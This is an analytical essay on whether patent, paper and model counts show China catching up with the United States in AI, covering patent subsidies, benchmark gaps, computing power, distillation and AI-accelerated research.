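Dang and Motohashi matched patent records with a survey of large and medium-sized Chinese companies and estimated that subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30 percent. An earlier draft estimated increases of 23 percent in applications and 26 percent in grants, so examiners were not filtering out the extra applications. Companies that spent more on research still obtained more patents, so the counts also contained information about innovation.

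In an early version of the study, Dang and Motohashi found that filing subsidies attracted weaker applications, which were granted less often. Rewards for grants raised the success rate but also led to narrower claims, which define what a patent protects. Each detail in a claim limits its scope, so the study measured narrowness by counting nouns. A narrow patent is easier to obtain but also easier for competitors to avoid. Counting only granted patents therefore doesn't reliably remove the effect of subsidies.

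In *Could government lead the way?*, Lin, Wu and Wu (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised both the number of patents and several measures of their quality, though the effect faded over time. The two studies measured quality differently, so subsidies could have improved patents in some respects while narrowing their claims.

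Neither study isolates AI, and both mostly cover years before the AI boom, but their estimates can give a sense of scale. If subsidies raised China's AI patent grants by 30 percent, removing that effect would lower the 2024 total from about 98,000 to 75,000, still nearly five times the American total. Dang and Motohashi cite an older study, which estimated that subsidies raised companies' tendency to patent by up to 160 percent. Removing an effect that large would leave China with about 38,000 grants, more than twice the American number. Subsidies would have to account for about 84 percent of China's AI patent grants to explain its entire lead.

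Ostertag argues that the state's role is small, citing the fact that state-owned companies and the government filed only 4 percent of Chinese patents in critical technologies. Private companies filed more than half and universities 27 percent. But private companies and universities could claim essentially the same subsidies as state-owned companies, so their share does not show that state incentives played no part in their patents. Fang and colleagues provide better evidence that these patents are useful. They find that private Chinese companies are more likely to cite AI patents from universities and state-owned companies than from other private companies.

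### The end of filing subsidies

In January 2021, the Chinese patent office, CNIPA, ordered local governments to stop paying for patent applications. In its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications* (2021), it criticised governments that "blindly pursue quantitative indicators" and promised action against "abnormal" applications, meaning those not filed to protect an innovation.

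According to China IPR (2021), a blog on Chinese intellectual property, subsidies for patent applications had to end by June 2021. Local governments could still pay up to half of the official fees for granted patents, including foreign ones, but had to stop before 2025. They also had to recover money that applicants had obtained by fraud. A later notice required cuts of at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022). CNIPA planned to continue its action against abnormal applications in 2022 and to stop them from spreading abroad, according to Mondaq's *China cracking down of abnormal IP applications*.

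Not every local government complied immediately. In November 2021, the city of Sanya announced new payments of up to 5,000 yuan for a Chinese patent and up to 50,000 yuan for a foreign one, according to the National Law Review. Payments for foreign patents also make international patent families a weaker test of quality, because the applicant no longer bears the full cost of filing abroad.

Filings in generative AI did not fall after the reform. China's annual total of published patent families grew by 64 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. The families published in 2024 and 2025 were mostly filed in mid-2022 or later, at least a year after filing subsidies were due to end, so those subsidies can't explain the growth unless local governments widely ignored the order. The reform may still have had some effect, hidden by the surge of filings that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led to in many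 countries. The American total grew faster, by 92 percent a year, though from a much lower level.

Patents are granted three to four years after filing, according to Dang and Motohashi, so many of the AI patents granted in 2024 were filed before the June 2021 deadline. The rise in China's share of AI grants between 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the reform's effect.

### How one company changed Japan's total

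A single company can also change a country's patent count by filing more. Japan had 398 generative AI families in 2023 and 3,835 in 2025, overtaking South Korea to rank third. Most of the increase came from SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group. WIPO counts 2,985 SoftBank families, almost all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. Without them, Japan's total would have roughly doubled instead of growing almost tenfold.

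SoftBank now owns the most generative AI patent families, ahead of Tencent with 2,702 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, with 1,083. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had only 35 patent filings in late 2025.

China's total does not depend on one company in this way. State Grid, an electricity company, was the most prolific Chinese applicant in 2024 and 2025, but its 853 patent families were only about 2 percent of the national total. Subsidies and targets are a bigger concern in China because they can influence thousands of applicants at once.

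## Do the counts show who can build the best AI?

China leads the United States in AI papers and patents but trails it in notable models. Organisations in the United States released 50 notable models in 2025, against 30 from China and five from South Korea, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is highly cited.

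Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count. As in full counting, a model counts for every country where an author of its paper works. A small specialised model counts as much as a company's flagship. Models can also qualify because their papers are highly cited, so the list is not fully independent of the paper counts. It is better evidence of how many groups do advanced work in each country than of which country has the best model.

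### The gap between the best models

In March 2026 the best American model, from Anthropic, led its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7 percent, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). The figure compares scores from Arena (Rogelberg, 2026), a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

A percentage lead in Arena scores is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. How often one model should beat another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the leading model scores about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow lead, but a vote on a single answer is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long piece of work.

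Later estimates vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily gave a figure of around 3 percent, which it called the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

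By early December the gap looked much larger. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁, 2026), a column on why American models have pulled ahead again, gives scores from an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 percent less. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the gap on the same index at 11 to 12 points, but the scores in 祁's column are 18 points apart.

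Much of the apparent change comes from changes to the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. 祁 notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and 12th on the new one. He thinks the new version is fairer, because completing long technical tasks now matters more than answering questions.

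Measuring the gap between models in months makes it easier to compare across tests. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one capability index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer, had published results that suggested a lag of only about two months.

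The table gives some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
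| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model matched the American models in mathematics but was far behind on both private benchmarks. Private benchmarks are generally more trustworthy, because developers can tune a model to public ones or let the answers get into its training data. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. But CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, and outsiders cannot rerun its private benchmarks.

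The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in another leading Chinese model. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tests of exploiting software flaws. The strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 of the tests on average.

A newer estimate is more favourable to China. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make several of the strongest open-weight models, though the estimate does not compare countries.

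*中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, argues that a single figure for the gap between Chinese and American models hides how much it varies by task. In June 2026 it judged Chinese models nearly equal to American ones in Chinese conversation, document reading and short video, but one to two years from matching them on long programming tasks.

### Why the counts miss leading companies

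Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities working alone produced one. Yet companies contributed only six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 17 in 2021. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models. The counts therefore increasingly cover research done outside the organisations that build the strongest systems.

OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation. Yet WIPO found only 48 OpenAI papers in its 2024 collection on generative AI, so the company ranked 325th by number of papers. Those papers had 11,816 citations, about 246 each, and OpenAI ranked 13th by citations. Alphabet was the only company among the top 20 institutions by number of papers, but eight of the top 20 by citations were companies. Citations are therefore a better guide to the leading companies than paper counts, though they don't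 cover work that a company keeps secret.

Patents are a worse guide. None of the three largest owners of generative AI patent families (SoftBank, Tencent and Ping An) is among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025. OpenAI's 35 patent filings cover product features such as code generation and text editing, not the design of the underlying models. WIPO infers that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. However, Alphabet and Alibaba, which were second and third for notable models, each own more than 800 generative AI patent families.

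### Do papers predict later capability?

ASPI treats high-impact papers as a sign of a country's "future technological level", in the words of Gaida and colleagues. Its main example is China's 2021 hypersonic missile test, which surprised many observers. Chinese laboratories wrote 48.49 percent of the high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics, and ASPI argued that this research would have given earlier warning, according to the South China Morning Post.

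Critics use aircraft engines to make the opposite point. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a French-American joint venture, despite China's large research lead in the field. Besides research, a modern jet engine depends on years of manufacturing experience and on safety certification. Within the same category of papers, then, research was followed by a weapon in one case but had not yet led to a competitive product in another.

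Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, doubts that centrally directed research will be effective and argues that breakthroughs need long-term science and grassroots entrepreneurship. ASPI accepts part of this criticism. Its *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) states that turning research into technology also takes investment, manufacturing and suitable policy. A heading in its 2024 report says of China's capability that "sometimes it's ahead; other times it's trying to catch up".

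Some Chinese commentators object to ASPI's motives, mainly accusing it of promoting a "China threat" to justify higher military spending. One columnist calls the institute "notorious" for promoting anti-China narratives, and another says that defence contractors supply about 57 percent of its funding, according to Asia Times. He attributes that figure only to "public information". These objections are a reason to be wary of terms such as "monopoly risk", but they aren't evidence that the counts are wrong. The white paper from two Shanghai institutions also puts China far ahead in AI papers.

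A region can publish many AI papers and still produce few notable models. Europe published about 50 percent more AI papers than the United States in 2024, but in 2025 it produced two notable models, while the United States produced 50. India published slightly more papers than the United States but is not among the countries Stanford HAI lists for notable models. The list of models is hand-picked, but these differences are too large to be explained by that. However, these paper counts include papers of every quality, whereas ASPI's forecast is based on high-impact papers.

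Natural language processing allows a closer test of that forecast, because China had matched the United States in annual high-impact papers in the field by 2021. Five years later the strongest language models were still American, and CAISI's April 2026 estimate of China's lag was no shorter than Epoch AI's average since 2023. If parity in papers led to parity in models within five years, the gap should have closed by now. ASPI can reply that the effect takes longer, but the forecast is hard to refute because Gaida and colleagues do not say when research should turn into better technology.

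The comparison also uses only each country's best model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Paper counts may be a better guide to how many strong developers a country has than to which country makes the best system.

### Researchers and methods behind Chinese models

Several Chinese developers have close ties to the universities that produce many of China's papers. According to CAISI, researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019. CAISI's testers judged that the company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Tsinghua contributed to 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, tying with Stanford for the most of any university.

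DeepSeek also relies heavily on people trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote its papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. This supports part of ASPI's argument, because a country's papers partly reflect how many able researchers it trains. It does not show that more papers would produce more companies like DeepSeek, since we can learn little about the average researcher from a small, carefully chosen team.

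Developers elsewhere have also adopted methods from Chinese laboratories. In 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model being trained writes several answers to each question, and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Earlier methods often used a second large model to predict the score. GRPO doesn't need that model, so it uses less computing power. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is among the developers that have since used GRPO.

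Chinese open models accounted for about 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to 虎嗅网. Downloads depend on price and availability as well as quality, and the strongest American models cannot be downloaded. Still, the downloads show that Chinese research has practical value outside China.

### Computing power

A shortage of advanced chips is one explanation for why China's research output has not produced the best models. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, and the United States restricts exports of the best chips to China. Private investment in AI in 2025 was also about 23 times higher in the United States, at $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion in China. Lynch cautions that the private figure understates Chinese spending, because the state also invests through government guidance funds. These funds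 put an estimated $912 billion into all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023.

祁 argues that the shortage now affects more than initial training. To learn long tasks, a model must attempt them repeatedly in simulated software environments, which takes more computing power as the tasks get longer. This fits the test results, in which Chinese models are weakest on long or unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

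More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, which came out two months later. Grok 4 scored only two points higher on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than both with about an eighth of Grok 4's computation. Research skill can therefore make up for some of a shortage of computing power. It can also reduce costs: CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

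### Distillation

Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, could instead make Chinese developers look more capable than their own research would. The most valuable outputs are now full records of a strong model's work on a task, rather than short answers. As 祁 explains, the record of a programming task shows how the model found a fault, tested a repair and changed its approach after a failure. A developer that collects many such records can teach its own model the same behaviour with much less computing power.

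Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September it reported similar activity on a larger scale. Qi points out that these are Anthropic's own findings, and that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed all the details.

The US government made a broader accusation that September, when three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's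 and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Distillation's contribution to Chinese progress is harder to establish. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who says the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. The public versions of American models have safeguards against cybersecurity work, so their outputs would contain few examples to copy. But a shortage of computing power, or less interest in cybersecurity at Moonshot, could also explain the weakness.

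### AI as a researcher

The link between human research and capability may also weaken as AI systems do more of the research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to 祁. METR thinks the company's use of AI in its own research is the likely main cause, although the estimate is uncertain. If better models speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few months could become a lasting difference in the pace of progress. China's many published researchers would then matter less, and access to the best models and computing power would matter more.
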